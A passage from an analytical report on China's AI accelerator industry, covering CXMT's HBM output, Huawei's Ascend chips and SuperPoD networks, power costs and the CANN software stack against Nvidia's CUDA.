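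Newer estimates of CXMT's HBM3E yield differ. Nomura put it at about 25% on 3 December, and Morgan Stanley put it at about 40% two days later, according to *中 메모리 추격 빨라졌다…CXMT, 예상 깨고 HBM3E 수율 40%* (장, 2026). Nomura's figure is for memory that has passed final testing. Morgan Stanley's may be for an earlier stage, which could explain the difference.

장 also cites reports that Samsung and SK Hynix had yields of only 10 to 20% when they began mass-producing HBM3E in 2024, so a poor start is normal. Some in the Chinese industry expect CXMT to reach 50 to 70% by the second quarter of 2027. That seems optimistic, since the Korean firms had far more experience with stacking and may still have needed up to two years to reach that range.

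### Is China making HBM in volume?

Epoch AI describes CXMT as increasing its HBM production, but in late November Downing (2026) wrote in *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* that no Chinese maker had HBM in volume yet. Both can be right, because CXMT has assigned wafers to HBM but customers will not receive much of it until long afterwards.

Epoch AI assumes a five-month gap between starting a memory wafer and finishing the accelerator that uses it. An accelerator finished in November 2026 would contain memory that CXMT started making in about June. Wang and colleagues say the company was still struggling to make 8-layer HBM3 reliably at that time. The figure of 30,000 wafers a month is a rate for the end of the year, and most of the memory from those wafers will reach customers in 2027.

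Some of the confusion also comes from mixing up HBM generations. Mujtaba reported in *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* that CXMT had delayed HBM3 to the second half of 2026. Wang and colleagues thought it increasingly likely that the company would skip HBM3 and go straight to HBM3E. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* describes trial production, with mass production possible in 2027.

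Morgan Stanley says mass production began in November. This is probably what Reuters' sources called "limited production", so the term "mass production" doesn't prove that the quantities are large. CXMT's new HBM packaging plant in Shanghai has also been delayed from mid-2026 to the end of the year, according to 장.

### How scarcity shaped the Ascend 950

The 950PR, the version of the Ascend 950 for prefill, has as much memory as the older 910C but half the bandwidth. It needs 25 milliseconds to read 40 GB of weights, enough time to do the arithmetic for about 310 tokens. Most serious prompts are longer than that, so faster memory would speed up prefill very little.

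The 950DT, which handles decode and training, has the scarce HBM. After prefill, a 950PR has to send the user's cache to a 950DT, but transferring 2 GB takes only 2 milliseconds at the chips' full link speed of 1 TB/s each way. Splitting the work therefore makes sense even for a company with plenty of HBM. Nvidia sells a chip similar to the 950PR, the RTX Pro 6000, which also combines 2 PFLOPS at FP4 with cheaper memory that runs at 1.6 TB/s.

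Huawei describes both HiBL 1.0, the memory in the 950PR, and HiZQ 2.0, the memory in the 950DT, as "proprietary HBMs". The label is doubtful for HiBL 1.0, which Epoch AI thinks is closer to LPDDR, the low-power memory used in phones, which CXMT makes in large quantities. A purported photograph of the 950PR shows memory modules too far from the logic dies to be HBM.

Ordinary LPDDR, at 8.5 billion bits per second per wire, would need about 1,500 data wires to reach 1.6 TB/s, compared with 64 in a typical phone. Epoch AI also considers the possibility that the memory is a custom design CXMT made for Huawei, which is plausible given how wide an ordinary LPDDR connection would have to be.

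The timing supports the theory that HBM was in short supply. Huawei had the 950PR in mass production in early 2026, when CXMT made almost no HBM, and left the 950DT until late in the year. If the first 950DTs carry only 96 GB, as Epoch AI assumes, then in the earlier example each has room for 28 users instead of 52, and its total output falls by about a fifth.

### Who makes Huawei's memory?

Eric Xu did not say who would manufacture the memory when he announced it in September 2025, as The Japan Times noted. Fourteen months later, according to Downing, Huawei was shipping its own HBM and still hadn't named the source.

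CXMT is the obvious candidate to supply Huawei's own-brand high-bandwidth memory. Another is XMC, a Wuhan chipmaker affiliated with Huawei. SJ Semiconductor packages XMC's wafers into stacks. In August 2025, Patel and colleagues described that operation as research-scale. Huawei could also be packaging foreign memory under its own name. Epoch AI's estimate for the 950DT mixes all three sources.

According to Epoch AI, the 950DT has four memory stacks, so each must deliver 1 TB/s to reach the chip's total of 4 TB/s. Standard HBM3 delivers about 0.8 TB/s per stack, so the memory must be either good HBM3E or a custom design.

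The Ascend 960DT is more demanding. If its 288 GB comes in eight stacks of 36 GB, each stack has to deliver 1.2 TB/s to reach the 9.6 TB/s total that ServerNews lists. Eight stacks at HBM3 speed would reach only 6.6 TB/s. CXMT's first HBM3E would therefore be too slow unless Huawei changes the interface.

This may be one reason Huawei has told some 960DT customers to find their own HBM, as Stan reported in November. The request also suggests that the chip can use standard foreign stacks and that Huawei doesn't expect to have enough memory of its own.

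Peddie (2026) reports in *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM* that Huawei researchers are due to present a custom HBM in February 2027 with a 4,096-bit interface, twice as wide as HBM4's. To reach 1 TB/s per stack, each wire would need to carry only 2 billion bits per second, less than a third of HBM3's signal speed, so the design would get high bandwidth from slow Chinese DRAM.

Manufacturing it could be harder. The design joins five layers by bonding whole wafers, so bad dies can't be removed before stacking. If four of the layers are memory and 35% of dies work, all four would work in 1.5% of stacks. If 90% of dies work, that would rise to 66%. The plan therefore depends on a much higher die yield, or on spare circuits that can repair many of the faults.

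### What the shortage does to prices

In September 2026, China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) cited a Reuters report that Huawei had raised the indicated price of a 950DT card to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), 20 to 50% more than two months earlier. Cambricon raised the price of its next chip by 20 to 30%.

At the $20,000 Epoch AI assumed, Huawei's 950DT matched Nvidia's B300 on bandwidth per dollar. At $37,000, it falls behind: if a B300 costs $40,000, the B300 gives almost twice as much bandwidth per dollar. Some of the difference may come from extra parts or taxes included in Huawei's price, but Chinese buyers who can't legally get a B300 have to pay that price anyway.

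### Substitutes for HBM

**LPDDR-type memory.** Huawei could build more chips like the 950PR and also use them for decode. In the table's example, a full 950PR gives each user 12.5 tokens per second, which is fast enough to read along with but too slow for a model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers. The user would wait more than 13 minutes, compared with 6 on a 950DT. Patel and colleagues reject slower memory for leading models because modern training also involves generating huge numbers of tokens. For prefill and smaller models, LPDDR-type memory is a good substitute for HBM, and China can make plenty of it.

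**Memory bonded onto logic.** Bonding DRAM to the face of a logic die, as Huawei plans to do in the long term, could give very high bandwidth even with old manufacturing processes. *China’s Dongfang Suanxin Unveils HBM-Free 14nm AI Chip* (Read, 2026) reports that a Shanghai start-up presented a 14 nm chip without HBM in July 2026 and claimed it has more memory bandwidth than Nvidia's H200, which has 4.8 TB/s. Ordinary memory on a circuit board could hardly reach that, so the chip probably stacks its memory.

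Capacity is the weak point of this approach. At the density of SK Hynix's HBM3, one layer of DRAM covering both of the Ascend 950's compute dies would hold about 16 GB. Matching the 950DT's 144 GB would take nine layers, all stacked on a hot processor. A single layer could still work well for small models, or as fast memory alongside slower memory.

Developers can reduce the bandwidth a model needs by storing its weights in fewer bits, activating fewer of them per token or shrinking the cache. In TrendForce's example, a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 GB at 16 bits and 35 GB at FP4. If the model in the earlier example shrank from 40 GB to 20 GB, the 950PR's minimum time per token would fall from 25 milliseconds to 12.5, close to the 950DT's minimum for the 40 GB version.

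This is probably the most useful substitute for China, because it lets memory that CXMT can already produce handle more jobs. But Epoch AI points out that the same advances help Nvidia, which is also short of HBM and may cut the memory of its next flagship chip. Halving the bytes halves the B300's time too, from 5 milliseconds to 2.5. If models come to need so little bandwidth that arithmetic becomes the limit, the B300's lead over the 950DT grows from 2 times to 4.5 times at FP8 and 6.75 times at FP4.

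## Connecting many weaker chips into one system

Huawei makes up for weaker chips by joining more of them with very fast links, in systems it calls SuperPoDs. Xu explained in 2025 that he expected mainland China to lag in chip manufacturing "for a relatively long time", so Huawei had to get more computing power out of the processes it could use.

Huawei's main system so far, CloudMatrix 384, joins 384 Ascend 910C chips. It has 1.7 times the 16-bit computing throughput of an Nvidia rack with 72 Blackwell GPUs, but it fills 16 racks instead of one and uses almost four times as much power.

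### Why large models need fast links

Leading models are too big for one chip, so engineers split them across many. Tensor parallelism divides the matrices in each layer between chips, which have to add their partial results together before the next layer can start. Sequence parallelism divides long texts between chips, which also exchange data in every layer. Data parallelism needs much less communication, because each group of chips trains its own copy of the model and shares updates only once per training step.

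*UB-Mesh* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) breaks down the traffic from training a Huawei model with 2 trillion weights. Tensor and sequence parallelism produced 97% of it, and data parallelism 1.3%. Tensor parallelism alone moved 1,775 GB. A chip needs 2 seconds to send that much at the 0.9 TB/s of a Blackwell rack, 4.4 seconds at CloudMatrix's 0.4 TB/s, and 18 seconds at the 0.1 TB/s that Epoch AI gives for links between Nvidia racks. Software can hide some of this time by computing and communicating at the same time.

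Using weaker chips increases the total amount of network a system needs. When *n* chips each hold *D* bytes of partial results, a common way to add them up is to pass pieces around a ring:

data sent per chip = 2 × *D* × (*n* − 1) ÷ *n*

Suppose a designer replaces 8 chips with 64 that are each an eighth as fast. Total arithmetic stays the same, but each chip now sends 1.97*D* instead of 1.75*D*. To finish as quickly, every weak chip needs a slightly faster link than the strong chip had, so the whole system needs nine times the bandwidth. (Engineers can reduce this penalty by splitting the model in other ways.)

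### Full-speed networks and hierarchies

A system's scale-up domain is the group of chips joined by its fastest network. In the simplest kind, the network is non-blocking, meaning every chip can send at full speed at the same time, whichever chip it is sending to. Nvidia's 72-GPU racks and CloudMatrix 384 both use non-blocking networks.

*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Huawei connected 384 chips into one system. The system has 48 servers with eight chips each, linked through a layer of 112 switch chips. Each switch chip has 48 ports, one for each server. Bandwidth between servers is less than 3% lower than within a server. Because every port is in use, this layout can't connect more than 384 chips. Adding another server would require switches with more ports or another layer of switches.

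For thousands of chips, Huawei uses a hierarchy instead. The UB-Mesh design has three main levels:

1. A rack holds 64 chips on eight boards. Each chip has direct links to the seven others on its board and to one chip on each of the other boards.
2. Sixteen racks form a pod of 1,024 chips. Each rack connects directly to six others.
3. Large switches join eight pods, for a total of 8,192 chips.

Huawei's interconnect protocol, UnifiedBus, runs on all of these links, so chips, processors and memory can exchange data without translating between protocols. However, fewer lanes serve the longer links. Each chip has 72 lanes, of which 16 lead out of the rack by default. Connections to neighbouring racks seem to use 12 of those, which leaves 4 for other pods.

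Huawei quotes 1 TB/s each way per chip for the Atlas 950, its first system of this kind. If Huawei divides the lanes as in the paper, a chip can send about 0.22 TB/s out of its rack and less than 0.06 TB/s to other pods. Connections between the most distant chips would then be slower than those between separate Nvidia racks. This is a rough estimate, and Huawei may have changed the split for the product.

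Epoch AI notes that Huawei has not published the system's bisection bandwidth, which is the rate at which one half of the system can send data to the other half, or the bandwidth between any given pair of chips. Those two figures would settle the matter. The 1 TB/s figure covers only how fast a chip can put data into the network.

The hierarchy makes the network much cheaper. Liao and colleagues estimate that it needs 98% fewer large switches and 93% fewer optical modules than a full-speed network, and that the network's share of system cost falls from 67% to 20%. In their simulations, training within a rack-based hierarchy ran 93 to 96% as fast as in the full-speed version. They used Huawei's own simulator, which the company calibrated against prototype hardware.

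Google uses a third layout, a torus, in which each TPU connects directly only to its neighbours. Its Ironwood pods join up to 9,216 chips. Liao and colleagues criticise the torus for low bandwidth between chips and poor performance when every chip sends data to every other chip. Ironwood has about the same FP8 speed per chip as Nvidia's B300, so large pods are not just a way to make up for weak chips.

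### What has shipped

| System | Chips | Link speed per chip, each way | Network | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 0.4 TB/s | full speed | more than 1,000 deployed |
| Huawei Atlas 950 | 8,192 announced | 1.0 TB/s | hierarchy | in commercial use, apparently with up to 1,024 chips |
| Huawei Atlas 960E | 4,096 | about 1.1 TB/s | not fully described | announced; chip due in early 2027 |
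| Nvidia Blackwell rack | 72 | 0.9 TB/s | full speed | shipping |
| Nvidia Rubin rack | 72 | 1.8 TB/s | full speed | shipping |
| Google Ironwood pod | 9,216 | 0.6 TB/s | torus | in use |

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 has many customers. The company had deployed more than 300 of the underlying systems by September 2025 and more than 1,000 a year later.

The Atlas 950 is harder to assess because there is no good public evidence that a system with the 8,192 chips Huawei announced is running. Huawei planned to show the Atlas 950 publicly for the first time in July 2026, according to Li's *Huawei to unveil largest Ascend SuperPoD at Xi-opened WAIC* (2026), and said in September that it was in commercial use. But Xinhua's *华为发布新一代AI算力基础设施* (2026) gives the maximum for that generation as 1,024 chips. The unit described in ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Massing 8,192-Chip Supernode Strategic Offensive to Smash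 Computing Bottlenecks* (2026) also had 1,024 chips, in 16 compute cabinets.

Huawei has also changed its plans for the next generation. In 2025 it announced an Atlas 960 with 15,488 chips for late 2027, but the Atlas 960E it unveiled in September 2026 has 4,096. Huawei may still build the larger system, and it says it can join many pods into clusters of up to 512,000 chips (Cooter, 2026, *Huawei aims to deliver faster AI chips, faster*). Pods in such a cluster communicate over an additional network, so the cluster does not behave like a single large pod.

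### CloudMatrix 384 compared with an Nvidia rack

The table compares CloudMatrix 384 with Nvidia's GB200 rack, the first 72-GPU Blackwell system. The power figures are SemiAnalysis' estimates from April 2025 and cover each whole system, including processors, switches and optics.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | Nvidia GB200 rack | Huawei relative to Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 times |
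| 16-bit arithmetic | 300 PFLOPS | 180 PFLOPS | 1.7 times |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,230 TB/s | 576 TB/s | 2.1 times |
| Link bandwidth, each way | 154 TB/s | 65 TB/s | 2.4 times |
| Power | 559 kW | 145 kW | 3.9 times |
| Arithmetic per watt | 0.54 TFLOPS | 1.24 TFLOPS | 0.43 times |

Huawei's CloudMatrix system leads Nvidia's on every total but uses 2.3 times as much energy per operation. Its lead in computing speed also depends on comparing the two at 16-bit precision. Huawei's 910C chips can't calculate with 4-bit numbers, so CloudMatrix peaks at about 580 PFLOPS, using 8-bit integers. Nvidia's newer Blackwell Ultra rack reaches roughly 1,000 PFLOPS at 4 bits.

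The next generation looks worse for Huawei. An Atlas 950 with 1,024 chips reaches 2 EFLOPS at FP4, while a single Rubin rack reaches about 2.5 EFLOPS. If all its chips are 950DTs, the Atlas still has 2.6 times the memory bandwidth and seven times the memory of the Rubin rack.

Only the full 8,192-chip version would be clearly ahead in arithmetic. Xu said it would have 6.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's Rubin rack and 56.8 times as many processors, counting each of a Rubin GPU's two dies separately, as Nvidia did at the time. Huawei's figures therefore imply that one Rubin die has more than eight times the computing power of one Ascend chip.

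### The DeepSeek-R1 test

The most detailed public results for CloudMatrix 384 come from Huawei, which built it, and SiliconFlow, a Chinese AI company that helped optimise the software. Zuo and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights, on 256 of the system's 384 chips. They used 96 chips for prefill and 160 for decode, with prompts of 4,096 tokens.

DeepSeek-R1 normally runs at FP8, which the 910C lacks. The team converted the model's main calculations to 8-bit integers, which the chip processes at about 1.5 PFLOPS, nearly twice its 16-bit speed. Accuracy on 16 benchmarks stayed close to that of DeepSeek's own service. The lack of FP8 therefore slows the 910C less than its 16-bit speed suggests, at least when engineers do the work of converting the model.

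The H100 figures below come from another team's published tests with SGLang, an open-source program for running models.

| Per chip | Ascend 910C | Nvidia H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill, tokens per second | 5,655 | 6,288 |
| Decode, tokens per second | 1,943 | 2,172 |
| Time per output token | 49 ms | about 56 ms |
| Requests at once | 96 | 128 |
| Decode tokens per second per TFLOPS | 1.29 | 1.10 |

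The 910C reached about 90% of the H100's throughput in both stages. The paper's headline prefill figure of 6,688 tokens per second is higher, but it assumes the work divides perfectly evenly between chips. Both decode results assume the software correctly guesses an extra token 70% of the time.

Zuo and colleagues emphasise the last row, where Huawei leads by 17%. This measure favours the 910C because decode depends mainly on memory bandwidth, which is nearly the same on both chips, so the chip with less computing power scores better per TFLOPS. The H100 is about 7% ahead per TB/s of memory bandwidth.

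Even so, 90% of an H100 is much better than the 60% that DeepSeek's researchers found. Huawei's engineers had tuned the software for this one model, so their result is probably close to the best the hardware can do. The comparison also leaves out the most relevant rival, Nvidia's 72-GPU Blackwell rack, because the Nvidia results come from H100s and H800s. A later paper, *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025), is also about Huawei's own service. No independent test of a complete CloudMatrix 384 seems to be public.

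### Which jobs suit a large pod

DeepSeek-R1 suits CloudMatrix because it is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain 256 separate blocks of weights, called experts, and each token uses only eight of them.

With few chips, each expert processes few tokens every time a chip reads that expert's weights from memory. Eight chips with 96 requests each generate 768 tokens at a time. Each token goes to eight of 256 experts, so an expert handles 24 tokens on average. With 160 chips, as in Huawei's test, the average rises to 480. Each die can then hold a single expert, and batching saves much more memory bandwidth.

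This requires constant communication, because every token has to travel to its experts and back in each of these layers. CloudMatrix is fast at collecting the results. With 256 dies taking part, Zuo and colleagues measured 149 microseconds for this step, compared with 360 on a cluster of H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links. Sending tokens out scaled less well. The rate per die fell from 71 GB/s with 8 dies to 54 GB/s with 256, which the team calls a bottleneck.

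This advantage is less certain in the larger, hierarchical pods. The mixture-of-experts models in the UB-Mesh simulations had only 16 or 32 experts per layer, and expert traffic made up 1.5% of the total in the training breakdown. With hundreds of experts spread over many racks, much more data would have to cross the scarce long-distance links. Epoch AI thinks the small size of most messages would help if software keeps traffic local.

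Other jobs gain little from a large pod:

- A small model that fits on a few chips doesn't need fast links to thousands of others.
- Tensor parallelism usually involves 8 to 64 chips, so one rack is often enough.
- Services that need very fast answers can't serve as many users at once. When Zuo and colleagues cut the time limit per token from 50 to 15 milliseconds, throughput fell from 1,943 to 538 tokens per second per chip.

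Huawei makes a larger claim for training. In its simulations of a 100,000-chip cluster, pods of about 4,000 chips achieved 2.75 times the utilisation of eight-chip servers, according to 财经网's *华为全联接大会2026启幕* (2026). Huawei also says that communication takes more than 40% of training time in clusters of ordinary servers. If the share were exactly 40%, removing all communication would raise utilisation by only 1.67 times (1 ÷ 0.6). For a gain of 2.75 times, communication would have to take at least 64% of training time, so the simulated baseline must be very slow. Eight-chip servers are also an easy baseline to beat, because Nvidia's current racks already join 72 chips.

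### Optics and failures

Copper cables are cheap and reliable, but at these speeds they can connect at most two cabinets, according to Xu. Nvidia keeps its 72 GPUs in one rack, so it can use copper throughout. Huawei's larger systems need optical links, whose modules convert electrical signals to light and back. These modules use more power and fail more often than copper cables.

Liao and colleagues estimate that a full-speed network for about 8,000 chips would have 633 faults a year, or about one every 14 hours, and that 574 of them would be in optical parts. If each fault stops work for 75 minutes, the system loses about 8% of its time. For UB-Mesh, they estimate one fault every 98.5 hours, which would reduce the lost time to just over 1%.

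These numbers leave out the chips themselves. If each chip failed once every five years on average, a 72-chip rack would lose one every 25 days and an 8,192-chip system one every five hours. UB-Mesh therefore adds a spare chip to each rack that can take over when one of the other 64 fails.

In the Atlas 960E, Huawei moved the point where electrical signals become light to within a few centimetres of the chip. Huawei (2026) says that 5,500 of its new optical units replace 48,000 ordinary modules and save over 550 kW, about as much as an entire CloudMatrix 384 uses. The replacement count is plausible, because both sets of parts have nearly the same total capacity. Huawei also promises 99.8% availability, which nobody can check until the system is in service.

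### How far cheap electricity helps

CloudMatrix 384 uses 2.3 times as much energy per operation as Nvidia's GB200 rack, so a Chinese operator would have to pay 43% of its rival's electricity price to match its power cost. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that provinces including Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting power bills by up to half for data centres that used Chinese chips, after technology companies complained about running costs. At half price, CloudMatrix's power cost per operation would be only 15% higher than the GB200 rack's.

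Electricity is also a fairly small part of the total cost. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, running CloudMatrix at full power for a year costs about $390,000. Running enough GB200 racks to provide the same 16-bit arithmetic would cost about $170,000. Over five years the difference is $1.1 million. If the 384 chips in CloudMatrix cost $20,000 each, the price Epoch AI assumed for the newer 950DT, they would cost $7.7 million in total, not counting servers or networking.

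China is also unlikely to run short of power for these systems soon. CloudMatrix uses about 1.5 kW per chip, including the supporting equipment. At that rate, the 1.5 million Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 would need 2.2 GW. China generates more than 10,000 TWh a year, an average of over 1,100 GW, so the chips would use about 0.2% of the country's output. Individual sites can still run into limits on grid connections and cooling, and a less efficient system reaches those limits sooner.

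Cheap power does not reduce the number of parts Huawei needs, however. One CloudMatrix 384 contains 768 logic dies and 3,072 stacks of HBM. Per unit of 16-bit computing throughput, it uses 3.2 times as many of each as Nvidia's rack, and HBM is Huawei's scarcest part.

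## Software for Chinese accelerators

Huawei can't make enough chips, so it especially needs software that uses as much of each chip's speed as possible. Several Chinese accelerators can now run a leading Chinese model on the day it is released. Training such a model from scratch is harder, and leading Chinese laboratories still mostly use Nvidia's chips for it.

### From a line of PyTorch to the chip

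Most AI developers write their models in PyTorch, an open-source framework that works with many kinds of chips. Multiplying a batch of inputs by a layer's weights takes one line of PyTorch. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026), a field study of Huawei's hardware, describes the software that turns such a line into work on an Ascend chip. The steps are roughly these:

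1. PyTorch hands the operation to an add-on called torch_npu, which finds the matching routine in CANN, Huawei's software platform.
2. CANN's compiler can merge the multiplication with neighbouring operations, so that the chip doesn't write intermediate results to memory only to read them back.
3. The chip runs a kernel, a small program for one operation. The kernel copies blocks of both matrices into on-chip memory, feeds them to the matrix unit and writes out the result. A vector unit handles simpler steps, such as scaling.
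4. If several chips share the layer, Huawei's communication library, HCCL, adds up their partial results.

Every step can waste time. *ForgeTrain* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Megatron-LM, a widely used training framework for Nvidia chips, one multiplication passes through seven layers of Python code before it reaches the kernel. If the kernel takes only microseconds to run, the chip may sit idle waiting for the next one. A kernel that cuts the matrices into badly sized blocks leaves arithmetic cells unused. Chips also wait for each other's results unless the software gives them other work.

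The same team measured where the time went when H100s trained a model with half a billion weights. Matrix multiplication took 56% of the computing time and ran at about 75% of peak speed. Attention, the operation that relates each token to the others, took 17% and ran at just under 40%. The rest went to steps with very little arithmetic. Overall, the computation ran at just under half of peak speed, and communication and idle time lowered that to 42%, even on Nvidia's mature platform.

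### Utilisation

Engineers call this share utilisation:

utilisation = achieved speed ÷ peak speed

For training, they usually work out the achieved speed from the number of tokens the chip processes. Each token takes about six operations per active weight, two to run the model and four to calculate how the weights should change. Suppose a chip with a peak of 800 TFLOPS trains a model with 10 billion active weights at 4,000 tokens per second. It achieves 6 × 10 billion × 4,000 = 240 TFLOPS, so its utilisation is 30%. (Some teams also count the arithmetic in attention, as *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) does, so published figures aren't always comparable.)

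A chip can have higher utilisation than another and still be slower. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports 21% utilisation for training on Nvidia B300s, or about 470 TFLOPS per chip. Huawei's *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) reports 30% on Ascend chips, apparently 910Bs. The fastest 910B peaks at 400 TFLOPS, so 30% is at most 120 TFLOPS per chip, about a quarter of the B300 figure. Slower chips reach high utilisation more easily because they need less data per second from memory and the network. Utilisation is therefore more useful for comparing software on the same chip than for comparing chips.

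### Why CUDA is hard to replace

Nvidia released CUDA in 2007 so that programmers could use its GPUs for more than graphics. Another company could write a similar programming language within a few years, but reproducing the software ecosystem around CUDA would take much longer.

Nvidia's libraries contain kernels that its engineers have tuned for many matrix shapes, number formats and chips. A researcher who changes a model's design will usually find fast kernels for the operations the new design needs, but on a newer platform some of those operations may be slow or missing.

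Debugging tools matter most in long training runs. If a model trains badly on thousands of chips, the cause could be the model, a kernel, the network or a single faulty chip. He et al. point out that some errors, such as adding numbers in the wrong order, are invisible in a single step but build up over the run. Nvidia's customers have tools for tracking down such faults, and can draw on solutions other users have found over the years.

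Nvidia also benefits from developers' familiarity with CUDA. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) traces Nvidia's position to 2012, when AlexNet, a neural network that ran on its GPUs, won an image-recognition contest. A generation of AI developers then learned on CUDA. The leading laboratories also adopted it early, and Epoch AI argues that their work keeps improving it, because they push the hardware to its limits and expose bottlenecks that Nvidia then fixes in its software or its next chip.

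Users sometimes fix the software themselves. When DeepSeek released its V4 model in April 2026, one of Nvidia's programs for running models handled it badly, and SemiAnalysis wrote part of the fix. AMD's software also did poorly for the first few days, but its engineers improved it greatly within a month. A rival platform can evidently catch up quickly on one popular model if good engineers concentrate on it, but doing the same for every new model is much harder.

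### CANN and the Ascend 950's new programming model

CANN dates from 2018 and has the same main parts as Nvidia's platform: a library of kernels, a compiler, a communication library and the software that runs programs on the chip. Huawei also offers MindSpeed, a training framework, and a version of vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving models. According to the field study, this version replaces large parts of the original and only partly matches what vLLM can do on Nvidia chips. Ascend users may therefore get new features late.

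Huawei kept CANN's compilers and libraries closed until August 2025, which made it hard for outsiders to fix a slow kernel or trace a bug. It then made the platform open source, according to Tom's Hardware's *Fragmented ecosystems and limited supply*.

The hardware was part of the problem. The vector units in earlier Ascend chips use SIMD (single instruction, multiple data), which applies one instruction to a long row of numbers, so the programmer has to arrange the data in rows first. CUDA uses SIMT (single instruction, multiple threads), in which the programmer writes code for one item and the GPU runs thousands of copies of it. Each copy can read from a different place in memory or follow a different branch.

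The CUDA style is much more convenient when data is scattered, as when a mixture-of-experts model collects the tokens meant for each expert. Huawei's Eric Xu said in 2025 that the Ascend 950 would support both styles and could fetch as little as 128 bytes from memory at a time, down from 512. For a program that needs 128 bytes from each of many scattered places, this would cut the amount of data read by three quarters.

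CUDA programs don't run unchanged on Huawei's 950. Engineers have to translate them and retune them for its memory and matrix units, but they can keep more of the original structure. The change does little for matrix multiplication, which runs on a separate unit. Nobody seems to have published a test of how much work the change saves.

### Three ways around CUDA

Huawei has chosen to build its own software platform, CANN, which lets it design chips and software together. Its lead in the domestic market gives developers a reason to learn CANN. Smaller Chinese chipmakers can't offer that incentive.

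Moore Threads and MetaX instead imitate CUDA. Their platforms provide close equivalents of its functions, so customers can adapt existing source code with few changes. (Nvidia's licence forbids translating compiled CUDA programs for other companies' chips.) Imitation gets programs working quickly but does little to make them run fast, because the best CUDA kernels rely on features of particular Nvidia chips. Someone has to rewrite those kernels for each imitator's chips, and Nvidia keeps adding features.

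The third strategy is to make the choice of platform matter less. Developers who stay within PyTorch never have to write a kernel. Developers who need to write their own can use a language such as Triton or TileLang, describing how to divide an operation into blocks and leaving most of the chip-specific details to a compiler. The same code can then run on several chips, if each has a good compiler.

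DeepSeek has put the most visible effort into this approach. On 30 September 2026 it released a version of TileLang for Ascend, along with libraries for matrix multiplication, attention and communication between chips. Each component corresponds to one it had already released for Nvidia chips. DeepSeek says that every TileLang kernel it uses in training now has a fast Ascend version, and that the components came close to the hardware's limits in several important tests (杨, 2026, *DeepSeek 开源华为昇腾基础组件*). DeepSeek and Huawei also worked together on a system of 128 Ascend 950s.

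These are DeepSeek's own results for individual operations. They don't show how fast a complete training run would be, or that DeepSeek has moved its training to Ascend. But most of the kernels used to train V4 are written in TileLang, so moving should now be much easier. The release also helps Huawei's own platform, CANN, because the tools run on top of it, as Uko (2026) notes in *DeepSeek and Huawei release open-source Ascend AI programming tools*.

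### Running finished models

In the best-known comparison of real performance, DeepSeek found that a 910C performs about 60% as well as an H100. McGuire cites this figure when discussing training, but press reports from February 2025 said it came from a test of inference (running a finished model) and that hand-tuned kernels could raise it. DeepSeek doesn't seem to have published the model or settings it used.

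On paper, the 910C has 79% of the H100's arithmetic speed, so a result of 60% means it used its peak about three-quarters as well as the H100 did. If the test was mostly decode, which is usually limited by memory bandwidth, the software did worse than that, because the 910C has 96% of the H100's bandwidth. Huawei and SiliconFlow later reached 90% on DeepSeek-R1, and tuning probably explains much of the rise, though the test conditions differ.

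Chinese chipmakers now also adapt to new models faster. TrendForce reports that several of them supported DeepSeek-V4 on its release day, which only Nvidia had managed in the past. The chipmakers' announcements include little about how fast the model runs, but DeepSeek clearly intended to use the hardware, since Fortune (2026) reports that DeepSeek expected to cut the price of V4-Pro, the larger version, once Huawei was making more Ascend 950s.

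Z.ai, another leading Chinese developer, tested its GLM-5.3-Flash model anonymously in the summer of 2026 and says Chinese chips handled every request, according to Yicai Global's *Z.AI Says Chinese Firm Is Behind Mysterious Model Ox Alpha* (2026). TechNode's *Z.ai completes construction of a 1GW-class AI data center using Chinese chips* (2026) reports that the company has also finished building a "1GW-class" data centre that uses only Chinese AI chips. If each chip used 1.5 kW, as in CloudMatrix 384, a full gigawatt would power about 670,000 chips. That is nearly half of the Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year, so the site is probably far from full.

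### Training

Hardware faults disrupt training more than inference. A company can serve a model on many small, separate systems and restart one that fails, but in a large training run a fault in one chip can stop thousands of others.

DeepSeek reportedly ran into such problems in 2025, when it tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips after the Chinese authorities urged it to do so. The Financial Times reported unstable performance, slow links between chips and shortcomings in CANN. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek never completed a training run and went back to Nvidia, keeping the Ascend chips for inference. DeepSeek has not confirmed this account. Tom's Hardware suggests that DeepSeek may have started working with CANN only that spring and lacked the time to move its software over.

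Huawei itself had more success at about the same time. It trained Pangu Ultra MoE, a model with 718 billion weights, on about 6,000 Ascend chips. Its engineers raised utilisation from 18.9% to 30.0%, which is like getting 59% more chips. They had found three main causes of lost speed:

- Chips waited for data from other chips. The engineers separated traffic within servers from traffic between them and overlapped both with arithmetic.
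- Memory filled up with intermediate results. The software recalculated some of these when it needed them and moved others to the server's main memory.
- Some experts received far more tokens than others. The software predicted which would be busy and moved them between chips.

The team also simulated about 10,000 possible model designs to find one that suited the hardware. In simulation, a 61-layer model trained nearly 15% faster than an otherwise identical one with 66 layers. Most customers can't design their models around the chip in this way. DeepSeek had built its software and earlier models around Nvidia chips, which may help explain why Huawei succeeded where DeepSeek reportedly failed.

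A utilisation of 30% is respectable for a mixture-of-experts model. A much smaller one reached 23.5% on H100s with Megatron-LM in tests by He and colleagues. The 30% figure for Pangu is Huawei's own, but the tests by He and colleagues give some independent support for Huawei's MindSpeed software, which reached 40.2% on an ordinary model with 1 billion weights.

Other Chinese companies have since used domestic chips for training:

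| Model | Year | Chinese chips | Stage of training | Source of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
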